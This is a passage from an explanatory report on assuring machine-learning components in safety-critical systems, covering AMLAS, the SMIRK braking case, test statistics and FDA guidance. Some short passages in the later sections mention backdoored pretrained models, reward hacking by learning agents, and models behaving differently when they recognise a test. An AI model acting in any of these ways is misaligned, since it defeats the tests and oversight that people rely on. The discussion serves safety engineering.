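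A dataset can include every condition and still have far too few examples of some of them, so AMLAS treats balance separately. The evidence for balance is usually a count of the examples of each condition. DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure had impressive reported accuracy, but 93.6 per cent of the patients in its training data were male, and hospitals would use it for women too. A balance requirement for sex would have exposed the problem before training. Fixing an imbalance can create other problems. The stop-sign team has few images of each wildlife warning sign, so it merges these signs into a single class. The classes are then more even, but the detector can no longer tell a deer sign from any other animal sign, so somebody should check that the car responds to all of them the same way.

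These properties give a reviewer definite questions to ask, but not a way to tell how much data is enough. Paterson and colleagues list among their open questions how a team could justify its data requirements from a safety perspective. No formula connects, say, 500 images of heavy rain with a particular rate of missed signs, so the team has to train the model and measure the rate.

### Why separate people check the model

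AMLAS divides the data into three sets. Developers use the development data to train and tune models, and the internal test data to compare them. They never see the verification data, which a different group uses once the developers think a model is ready.

Internal test data become less trustworthy as developers use them. Suppose a team trains 20 models that each misread 1 per cent of signs, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Each model should make about ten errors, but if the errors are independent, the luckiest of the 20 will typically make only about five. If the team picks that model, its score will make it look about twice as good as it is, even though nobody has cheated. Testing the chosen model on new images removes this bias.

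Hawkins and colleagues also argue that keeping the verification data secret from developers forces them to solve the general problem. Training can fit almost any individual example, so developers who learn that their model fails on a particular foggy photograph can make it pass on that photograph without making it any better in fog.

They also want verifiers to think differently from developers, who need data that represent normal operation. Verifiers should look for realistic ways to break the model, so their data can be unbalanced on purpose. In one of their examples, a car uses full-beam headlights in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. Data collected from ordinary driving would be unlikely to contain that combination. How separate verification needs to be from development depends on how critical the model is. It might mean data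 from another hospital, a different team, or a different organisation.

Verifiers can sometimes add mathematical proof to their tests. For a given image, a tool might prove that no change to the pixels below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such a result does little to show how the model will behave in rain, because rain is not a small uniform change to pixels. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool called DeepCert that works with fog levels instead, so a team can check whether the model fails at levels the car is likely to meet. They add that current techniques cannot handle networks as large as those in many industrial applications.

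The final stage moves the model into the real system, where conditions may differ from those in the laboratory. Under the 2021 guidance, the team predicts the model's likely errors and designs the rest of the system to tolerate them. For example, a car can ignore a gap of a few frames in its detection of a pedestrian, because pedestrians do not suddenly disappear. The 2025 version places more emphasis on recording assumptions about the hardware, software and environment, and on monitoring them throughout the system's use. If the car's computer stores the model's parameters less precisely than the training computer did, which was one of Dstl's concerns, the team has to repeat the verification tests on the car's computer.

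Monitoring can also lead a team to revisit the earliest stages of development. Paterson and colleagues report that one group applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, the group found a hazard that nobody had identified at the design stage. The system could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This discovery led the group to re-examine its original hazard analysis.

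### SMIRK, a complete safety case

Applying AMLAS in full is a better test of it than reading its orderly description. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believed was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. A group of Swedish companies and researchers built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and publicly released the software, data and safety case.

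In SMIRK, a simulated radar detects an object ahead. If the car would hit it within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters examines the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks whether the image resembles the training data. Its main part is a second network, which compresses the image and reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unfamiliar, and the system does not brake for it.

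The group identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something harmless, which they called ghost braking, and the driver could not counteract that. They limited the operational domain to a rural single-lane road on a clear day with the sun overhead, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

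The data came from 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. The simulator had eight human figures, and the group used different ones in each data set so that the network could not do well in testing by recognising figures from its training data. The internal test set had 139,526 images and the verification set had 208,884. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model led the verification.

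| Requirement | Network alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% correct detections within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed pedestrians within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 3% of five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network failed the third requirement on its own but passed with the cage. The group then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions was covered. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit them. In 13 scenarios with simple shapes instead of a pedestrian, SMIRK never braked.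 Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements.

The published figures are inconsistent, though. The fourth requirement, as the group first states it, allows two or more misses in only 1 per cent of sequences, but the test applied a limit of 3 per cent. The observed 2.3 per cent therefore passed the test even though it exceeds the limit in the written requirement. Perhaps someone mistyped a number or relaxed the limit.

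The safety cage also has a drawback that the overall results don't show. It reduced false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Most of the extra misses involved the male road worker, one of three human figures in the verification set. The others were a woman in business clothes and a child. The component missed the road worker in 54 images without the cage and in 2,600 with it. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. If the three figures appear about equally often at that range, as the scripted scenarios suggest, the component with the cage missed the road worker in roughly 8 per cent of the close images of him.

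The component still passes the 7 per cent limit because that limit applies to pedestrians in general. But another of the group's requirements is that it must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group and show that the component meets the limits for them, with 0.81 per cent missed within 50 metres. The miss rate for the road worker at that range is about ten times higher. Once the cage rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so a later image can't correct the mistake. SMIRK did brake for the road worker in all eight system tests that included him (four of the 25 scenarios, each repeated with slightly different speeds and distances). That is some reassurance, but eight encounters are too few to rule out a problem that affects about one close image in twelve.

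The likely cause lies in the data stage. The figures in the training data were a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual clothes and a man in a suit, so the cage probably classed work clothes as unlike its training data. The full dataset included every type of pedestrian in the operational domain, as the data requirements specified, but the training portion did not. With only eight figures, the group could not train on every type and also verify on figures not used in training, so AMLAS's requirements for complete data and independent verification conflicted.

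Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They did not systematically analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real car, though they expect that the data and deployment stages would change most. Apart from drifting clouds, almost nothing varied in the simulated scenes, so the network saw very few examples of anything other than pedestrians, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. They took the 93 per cent threshold from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed it through a feasibility analysis and system tests. The analysis and tests can show that 93 per cent is achievable, but not that it is safe enough on a road.

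Other groups have since applied AMLAS in less artificial settings. Besides the prostate cancer system, Paterson and colleagues mention a wildfire alert system and the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The AI Clinician team found the first two stages hardest, because clinicians, safety engineers and developers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment when the right treatment is uncertain.

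### Similar approaches in other guidance

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance for autonomous systems, SCSC-153B, divides the problem by layer instead of by stage. It has objectives for the data, the task, the algorithm, the software that implements the algorithm and the hardware that runs it. One objective is that the data capture the behaviour the developers want, and another covers the choice of algorithm. Dividing by layer makes it harder to forget the software and hardware, which AMLAS mostly leaves to its last stage, but it gives a team less help with the order of the work and how one piece of evidence supports the next.

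The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. It aims to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will work on new inputs. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA draws a W, in which the team first goes down from requirements through data to training, then up to verify the trained model. The team then goes down again to convert the model for the aircraft's computer, and up to verify the converted version. The second half of the W addresses the same risk as the deployment tests in AMLAS, but gives it much more prominence.

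Standards bodies are moving in the same direction. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than a full international standard. EASA opened a consultation in November 2025 on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, began joint work in 2019 on a process standard for machine learning in aircraft, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. A developer who follows any of these must still explain why the evidence is good enough for a particular component, since, for example, how much driving in rain a data set should include depends on where the car will be used.

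### Whether the paperwork produces confidence

Critics can fairly object that a team could do all of this and learn very little about whether its component is safe. The original AMLAS calls for 34 separate documents, data sets and other items. Borg and colleagues found that it produced a large safety case even for one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather. Some of the evidence is also weak. In the learning stage, the claims that the model type, parameters and process are appropriate all rest on the development log, which the developers write themselves. The patterns repeatedly use "appropriate" and "sufficient", which are vague in the same way as Dstl's three principles. Paterson and colleagues claim "some evidence of applicability" from the published cases, but those cases show only that teams can complete the process, not that it makes their components safer.

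The usual reply is that each argument must include the conditions that would defeat its claim. If a data argument is only that the team took care to cover all pedestrians, a reviewer has nothing to test. The team could add that the claim fails if the component misses any one type of pedestrian more than 7 per cent of the time within 50 metres. A reviewer of SMIRK could have checked this condition in an afternoon from the group's existing results, and would probably have found the road worker. For the stop-sign detector, it would help to add that the claim about requirements fails if a model can score 0.90 and still miss more than 5 per cent of signs.

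AMLAS requires teams to state the assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties in their arguments, and to justify any mismatch between the data and the data requirements. But a team can write down an assumption without ever checking it. Stating in advance what result would defeat the argument is more demanding, especially if the team assigns someone outside the development group to look for that result.

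SMIRK gives some support to both sides. Its developers held two formal inspections, handed verification to a separate company and submitted the safety case to peer review, yet the mismatched limit and the road worker's results still reached publication. An outsider can find both problems, however, only because the developers wrote down their requirements stage by stage and published separate results for different kinds of pedestrian, instead of reporting only 94.4 per cent correct detections.

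Even well-chosen defeaters cover only the failures people think of. Neither team in the earlier low-sun example would have listed backlit stop signs. Sound work at every stage may still not determine how a model will behave, because the same training process can produce models that pass the same tests but behave differently in use.

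## The case for judging the finished behaviour instead

If one training process can produce models that behave differently in use, a developer may learn more by examining the finished model than by describing how they made it. Wassyng and colleagues' comparison with baby walkers follows this logic, since a certifier can test a walker without knowing how the factory built it. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* argues this more fully for conventional software. Jackson calls most existing approaches indirect because developers adopt practices that people believe lead to dependable software, then cite their adherence to those practices as the reason to trust the product. A critic can accept that the developers followed the practices and still question whether the practices work. Jackson would have developers state the system's critical properties and give evidence that this particular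 system has them.

### Why process evidence is indirect

Process evidence works well in some industries. A bolt factory can test a sample of its bolts and infer the strength of the rest, because the same machines made all of them. Jackson argues that this kind of quality control doesn't carry over to software. Data about one product may not apply to the next, even in the same company, because a software team designs something new each time.

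The software industry also has little evidence about which practices work. US authorities keep records of every fatal road accident, about 40,000 a year when Jackson wrote, and one group of researchers used such data to link the stiff, high chassis of pickup trucks to the danger they pose to other drivers. The software industry has no comparable data. Jackson's main example is DO-178B, which requires a costly form of test coverage called MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. According to Jackson, studies had yet to substantiate its benefits. An aircraft maker could therefore meet the requirement without knowing how much doing so had lowered the failure rate.

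*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates how much a good track record can show. Suppose a company has used one method on n similar projects, and all n products were reliable enough. For an assessor who started with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next product will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92 per cent, and the company would need 998 to reach 99.9 per cent. It would also have to know that every earlier product was reliable enough, which is difficult if the target is very demanding. Littlewood and Strigini found little quantitative evidence of success for most development methods. Their later paper, *Software Reliability and Dependability*, lists more rigorous use of process evidence among the field's research needs.

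### Arguments that do not depend on process

In a 2020 article for the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems*, Standish and Hadley, two Dstl engineers, considered what could replace process compliance. A buyer who accepts only aircraft software developed to DO-178C rules out products with other good evidence, such as a long service record, some of which might be lighter or use less power. Standish and Hadley would assess whatever evidence a product has, including partial compliance, service data and outside oversight. Since each product would have a different mix of evidence, they suggest dropping labels such as "DO-178C DAL B compliant" (DAL is the standard's integrity level).

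They also complain that many standards don't state which objectives matter most. An assessor who finds one objective unmet can't tell from the standard how much less confident to be. They add that people usually examine service data only when something goes wrong, although trouble-free use could show that earlier confidence in the process was justified.

Standish and Hadley acknowledge that this approach has drawbacks. Assessors lose the fixed benchmarks of a standard and have to rely more on expert judgement. Two experts may disagree about the same service record, so Standish and Hadley want judgements that experts can defend and, where possible, agree on, even if another panel might not reach exactly the same ones. A supplier could also choose metrics that make its product look good.

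Standish (2020), in *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, turned the idea into a decision tool that combines experts' ratings of each piece of evidence. The tool uses fuzzy logic, which calculates with graded judgements such as "fairly relevant". After applying it to several defence projects, Standish concluded that diverse evidence can achieve a level of compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach. But equivalent compliance doesn't show that software assured in these two ways fails equally often. Critics of process standards also point to the lack of an established link between compliance and failure rates.

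*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that measuring software's failure rate matters because UK safety practice expects developers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. A developer that could measure the rate but only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. Ashmore accepts that measurement suits only some software, so standards are unlikely to require it.

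### What a test without failures can show

The arithmetic behind the road-sign test applies to any series of independent trials. Let p be the probability that the component fails on one trial. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a system that runs continuously, such as a flight controller, n becomes the number of hours.

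| Target | Failure-free testing needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 50 minutes at one test a second |
| One failure in a million demands | 3 million demands | 35 days at one test a second |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours | About 342,000 years |

A "demand" is an occasion when the component has to act, such as the approach to a stop sign. Testing a sign recogniser on three million demands requires correctly labelled photographs of three million separate encounters with stop signs, which are harder to obtain than the computing time.

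A single error in 3,000 photographs weakens the result considerably, raising the upper bound from one in 1,000 to about one in 630. Higher confidence also requires more tests. Jackson reports that 99 per cent confidence in a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 5,000 tests without a failure, or nearer 20,000 if testers have already found ten bugs. He points out that each bug found is evidence that there are more to find, although many programmers feel reassured when testing finds them.

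The formula also shows how little a small test can establish. SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, braked in all 25 of its system tests with a pedestrian. If those encounters had been random, the upper bound on its probability of not braking would be 11 per cent, or 31 per cent for the eight encounters with the road worker. Even these bounds are optimistic, because the scenarios were not a random sample.

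### Why testing cannot reach the highest levels

Littlewood and Strigini defend a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, although it may look absurdly strict. Even at that rate, a system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has several systems that could fail this badly.

Butler and Finelli estimated in 1991 that testing would take about 114,000 years. They gave an even longer figure in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, because they assumed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A tester would wait an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

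They found an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can check ten inputs a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Digital flight control doesn't qualify because it takes ten or more inputs every second. A component that reads stored photographs can also run much faster than real time, but only if somebody has collected enough photographs.

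Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, which updates an observer's prior belief with the test results. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no prior belief about it should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours, the observer should therefore be 99 per cent confident about the next ten hours but only 50 per cent confident about the next 1,000. To give the program an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the observer would need a billion hours of testing or a very strong prior belief. Even an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours after testing for 1,000 has to believe the program is that reliable almost from the start. Process evidence could supply such a belief, but only if somebody had shown that the process deserves it.

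Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults tend to appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in one experimental program and estimated that 23 faults would have to be removed before it was reliable enough, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

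Building several versions and letting them vote helps less than we might hope, because a sign that is hard for one recogniser is probably hard for the others. If three recognisers each failed on one sign in 1,000 and their failures were independent, at least two would fail together on about three signs in a million. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments with conventional programs in which separately written versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

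Jackson doesn't think testing alone can justify the highest levels of confidence either. His direct evidence includes analysis of the program, and he advises developers to keep designs simple so that the critical properties are easier to show. Since reviewers can't read a network's parameters and proof techniques don't yet scale to many industrial networks, direct assessment of learned components relies more on testing than direct assessment of conventional software does.

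### Benchmark accuracy and safety

Machine-learning developers often report accuracy, the share of correct answers on a fixed set of test data. *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that use Machine Learning* (McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter, 2019) compares these scores with safety targets, drawing on a study for Dstl led by the consultancy Frazer-Nash. A good AI program might exceed 95 per cent accuracy on a standard benchmark, while high-integrity systems have failure rates of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per hour. The presentation concludes that even 99 per cent accuracy implies a failure rate at least 1,000 times too high.

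The gap is real, but the factor of 1,000 comes from comparing an error rate per image with safety targets per hour, so it holds only if the system makes one decision an hour. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a recogniser that met 100 signs an hour would make about one error an hour, while one that met a sign every 100 hours would make about one every 10,000 hours. Many of those errors might also be harmless, or another part of the car might correct them. To compare a benchmark score with a safety target, a developer has to know how often the component acts and which of its errors matter.

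McCloskey and colleagues also give an example in which accuracy is misleading. An access-control system has to admit ten authorised people out of 1,000 and keep everybody else out. A system that refuses everybody is useless, because the authorised people can't get in, but it makes the right decision about 990 of the 1,000 people, so its accuracy is 99 per cent (the presentation gives 99.9 per cent by mistake).

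A second system might admit nine of the ten authorised people and wrongly admit nine of the other 990. It would also make ten errors, giving it the same 99 per cent accuracy. That might be acceptable for an office, but at a weapons store nine intruders could be much worse than a locked door. Anyone who judges a component by its behaviour therefore needs to set a separate limit for each dangerous type of error, and to derive those limits from the hazards.

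### The FDA's credibility framework

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) bases its assessment on the finished model and its use. This draft guidance is for companies that use AI to produce information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. It defines credibility as trust, established through evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering a question.

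Suppose a company wants a model to measure tumours on scans from a drug trial. The company would first define the question (did the drug shrink the tumours?) and the context of use, and then assess the model risk. That risk depends on model influence (how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious a wrong decision would be). The model has less influence if radiologists also measure every tumour than if its measurements are the only ones. In both cases, the consequence is serious if the trial's results determine whether the drug goes on sale, because patients could end up taking a cancer drug that doesn't work.

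The company then plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. The FDA wants the effort to match the risk, so a riskier use calls for stricter performance criteria, more thorough documentation and possibly closer oversight.

Under this framework, a company has to show that a model is credible for a particular use, and can't establish credibility once for its whole development process. If the company later used the tumour model to decide which patients should stop treatment, it would need a new assessment, even though the development process was the same. Evidence about the process is still relevant, because the company's plan should describe the development data and training as well as the evaluation.

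The FDA adapted the ideas of a question, a context of use and model risk from ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. These ideas transfer easily to learned models because they concern the decision rather than the type of model. Evidence transfers less easily because the equations in a physics-based model give engineers some reason to expect sensible behaviour between the points they have tested, while a learned model often gives them none.

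In July 2026 the US health department's guidance portal still listed the FDA document as a draft, and even a final version would make only non-binding recommendations to companies. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that month that several senior officials had left, including the commissioner and the chief AI officer, and that the pace of the agency's AI plans was uncertain. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency had agreed on ten broader principles. These principles, listed in EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, include a clear context of use and risk-based performance assessment, but also data governance and good model development practices, so neither agency seems to regard test results as enough by themselves.

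### Test results depend on process too

Defenders of process evidence can fairly reply that the 3/n rule holds only under certain conditions, and whether a test met them depends on how people ran it. Suppose the 3,000 photographs of stop signs came from videos of just 100 junctions, with 30 frames from each. Frames from one video are nearly identical, so the test amounts to something closer to 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Or suppose the 3,000 photographs were independent, but 600 had leaked into the training data. The other 2,400 could then support an upper bound no lower than one in 800, though the test report would show 3,000 correct answers in both cases.

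A gap in the data can do more damage. In the earlier low-sun example, the test photographs left out one real sign in 200, and the recogniser misread all of those signs. A perfect score on 3,000 other photographs then supports, at best, a claim that the overall error rate is below about six in 1,000. Collecting more photographs of the same kind could never bring that limit below five in 1,000.

Even the right mix of photographs depends on who drives the car. Suppose a recogniser misreads one sign in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. A driver who sees 5 per cent of signs at night gets an error about once in 1,700 signs, which meets the requirement of one in 1,000. A night-shift worker who sees 60 per cent of signs at night gets one about every 170 signs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) extends this idea to the models behind chatbots.

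Reliability engineers use an operational profile to describe how likely each kind of input is in use. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combined such a profile with tests of how well a classifier handles small changes to its inputs, to estimate the probability that it will misclassify a random input in use. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, but described testing of learned components against an operational profile as "still in its infancy". The estimate depends on the profile, so a reader has to know where the team got the profile.

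Retraining causes a further problem. It can change every parameter, so the failure-free record strictly belongs to the old model. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and receive a new model every month. Each version accumulates about 300,000 hours, which can support a claim of about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour and no better. Carrying confidence over from one version to the next requires an argument about what the retraining changed, and that is process evidence again. (General-purpose models add another difficulty, since some may behave differently when they recognise a test.)

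Supporters of direct assessment can accept most of this and still keep their main point. A test depends on the testers' process, which is usually much smaller than the developer's and easier to inspect. A regulator could collect its own photographs, keep them secret, and test each new version without trusting the developer's account of its training. That would be strong evidence for a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, and probably better evidence than any description of how the developer labelled its data.

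The same regulator could do very little to check a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a long failure-free test with a good development record raises confidence, but not by nearly enough to support such a claim. They concluded that nobody had a way to validate such claims for complex software, and that engineers had to take this into account. For a learned component, the obvious way to do so is to design the rest of the system so that safety doesn't depend on the component failing so rarely.

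## Choosing the AI paradigm and limiting what depends on it

Early in a project, developers choose which functions to implement with machine learning, which kind of AI to use and what will catch its mistakes. These choices largely determine how much the system will depend on a learned component. An AI paradigm is a broad kind of technique, such as hand-written rules, supervised learning or reinforcement learning. Guidance on learned components generally calls for a claim that the chosen paradigm suits the problem. To support this claim, a developer has to compare the paradigm with the alternatives, including not using machine learning.

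### Whether to learn at all

Ashmore and Sharp draw on Salay and Czarnecki when they remark that complete requirements favour conventional software. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the consultancy Adelard similarly argues that engineers could probably build a function without AI if they could work out the right output for every possible input.

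The plant shutdown function meets this condition, because a rule about two sensors and 500 degrees covers every input. Pedestrian detection doesn't meet it, because nobody knows how to break down even a clear requirement like "find every pedestrian within 50 metres" into statements about pixels that a programmer could implement. If a hand-written detector missed a third of pedestrians and a neural network missed one in 500, the hand-written detector would be far more dangerous, even though reviewers could trace every line of it. Conventional software is therefore preferable only where it can do the job well enough, and a team may have to build a simple version to find out.

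A team can also use learning for only part of a system. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two designs for autonomous vehicles. In an end-to-end design, one network turns sensor readings directly into steering and speed commands. In a modular design, separate components recognise objects and plan a path, so developers can use learning for recognition and write the rest by hand. They can also state what each module is responsible for, which is hard to do for the parts of a single large network. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, point out that a learned function used on its own must meet every safety requirement of the job it performs. They think using one this way might be acceptable on an aircraft where those requirements are minimal, but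 probably not where they are moderate or high.

Developers also have to decide when learning stops. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a system that keeps learning in use, because the developer would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe.

### How the paradigms differ

| Paradigm | Problems it suits | Where developers express the requirement | Typical errors | Evidence it permits |
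|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules and search | People can state the rules, or what makes one solution better than another | The rules, or the cost that the search minimises | Cases nobody foresaw; a cost that leaves something out | Review, traceability, structural coverage, sometimes proof |
| Supervised learning | People can recognise right answers but can't write down how | Labels and the loss function | Overfitting, wrong labels, too few examples of rare events | Tests on labelled examples the developers never saw |
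| Unsupervised learning | Nobody knows the categories in advance | The choice of data and the measure of similarity | Groups that correspond to nothing important | Expert review; error rates only if somebody labels a test set |
| Reinforcement learning | A sequence of actions whose result is easier to score than each step | The reward and the training environment | High reward for unwanted behaviour; situations never tried | Many trial runs, scored by something other than the reward |
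| Pretrained foundation models | Varied tasks with language or images, and few examples of the task itself | The prompt and any further training | Plausible but false output; hidden backdoors | Tests on the actual task, often with little information about the original training |

A route planner, for example, uses search to find the fastest route on a map. Engineers can prove that some search methods always find this route, but they need other evidence that the map is up to date and that travel time is the right thing to minimise.

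Unsupervised learning has no labels, so other choices determine which features of the data most affect the result. Clustering, a common method, groups data points that are close together by some measure of distance. Suppose an engineer uses it to find failing pumps from their temperature in degrees and vibration in millimetres. If temperatures vary by 50 degrees and vibration by half a millimetre, the distance between two pumps depends almost entirely on temperature, and a pump with a worn bearing may be grouped with the healthy ones. The choice of units is then part of the safety requirement, and a reviewer could easily overlook it.

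The available evidence also differs between models within a paradigm. Random forests and neural networks can both learn from labelled examples, but the trees in a random forest have branches, so testers can measure how many branches their data exercise in each tree. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) suggests this measure in SCSC-153B. For neural networks, it suggests measuring which neurons, or combinations of them, become active during testing, but adds that this isn't directly equivalent to coverage of conventional code. If the two models perform equally well, the random forest may be easier to assure.

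Foundation models are large models already trained on broad data, which a developer adapts with a prompt or further training. Adelard warns that language models produce plausible but false statements, that developers can't generally prevent this, and that the wider system must therefore detect and correct it. Any pretrained model could also contain a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes it misbehave only in very specific circumstances. Ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger a backdoor, so the Safety Critical Systems Club asks developers to justify using a pretrained model and to get it from a trusted source through a secure channel.

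### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes a series of actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action, so that the agent collects as much reward as possible. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, the staged method of Hawkins and colleagues, to this paradigm and illustrates the result with a simulated delivery vehicle.

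The data stage changes most, because the agent generates its own experience by acting and there is no fixed collection of examples to check. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, replaces the three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The four properties of good data apply mainly to the simulator and the training plan. For example, an accurate simulator reproduces how the vehicle would move in the real world, and a balanced plan makes the agent explore and revisit situations where appropriate.

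Requirements change too, because one action is hard to judge by itself. A sharp turn may be safe or dangerous depending on what the vehicle does next, so Imrie and colleagues state their requirements for whole trips. In at least 60 per cent of trips, the vehicle must reach its goal before its 250 units of energy run out. It must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and it may hit the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of trips.

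The agent learns only from the reward. It gains points for getting closer to the goal, and loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. One collision therefore carries the same penalty as 100 steps in unsafe zones, a ratio that appears nowhere in the requirements. The reward does not reflect the limit of 20 steps, because the agent loses the same amount for the 21st step as for the first, and it has no term for energy. Small mistakes in the reward can also have large effects. The published formula subtracts the penalty but gives it a negative value, so taken literally it awards ten points for a collision. The trained vehicle hit the obstacle in fewer than 8 per cent of trials, so the mistake is probably only in the paper, but the same mistake in the code would have rewarded the vehicle for crashing.

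| Result | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 on a trip | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues judge that the vehicle complied in the random trials but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, and they advise going back to the data stage. The random trials are less reassuring than that judgement suggests. A score of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 57 to 63 per cent, and an average of 15.5 steps doesn't show that every trip stayed below 20. The vehicle must have run out of energy in about a third of the developers' trials, although successful trips used only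 89 units on average. It probably got stuck in many of those trials, and the training plan may have contributed by allowing 500 steps per attempt when the energy would last for only 250.

A typical error in this paradigm is reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. The delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its load. An agent can also learn the wrong goal. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a programmer who thinks an agent has learned to go to the goal square, when it has really learned to go to any green square. Verifiers can't detect either problem from a high training reward, so they need measures that don't depend on the reward, and tests in which the goal square isn't green.

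Verifiers also need to know how much of the problem the agent has tried in training. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests counting combinations of situations and actions. The delivery vehicle has 48 distance readings. Even if each could only be "near" or "far", there would be about 280 trillion possible sets, while the initial training plan allowed at most 250,000 steps. Many of those sets can't occur in practice, but the agent still has to generalise to most of the situations it meets.

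The team in the example justifies its choice of algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, only by saying that it suits continuous states and actions, such as distances and wheel speeds. That is a reason to prefer it to reinforcement-learning methods that need a short list of possible actions, but not a reason to prefer reinforcement learning to a conventional path planner. Imrie and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning for problems where an explicit model of the environment is unavailable or hard to build, yet they state that their simulator captures this environment perfectly. In a real safety case, a reviewer should ask why the team didn't use a planner.

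### What counts as evidence of suitability

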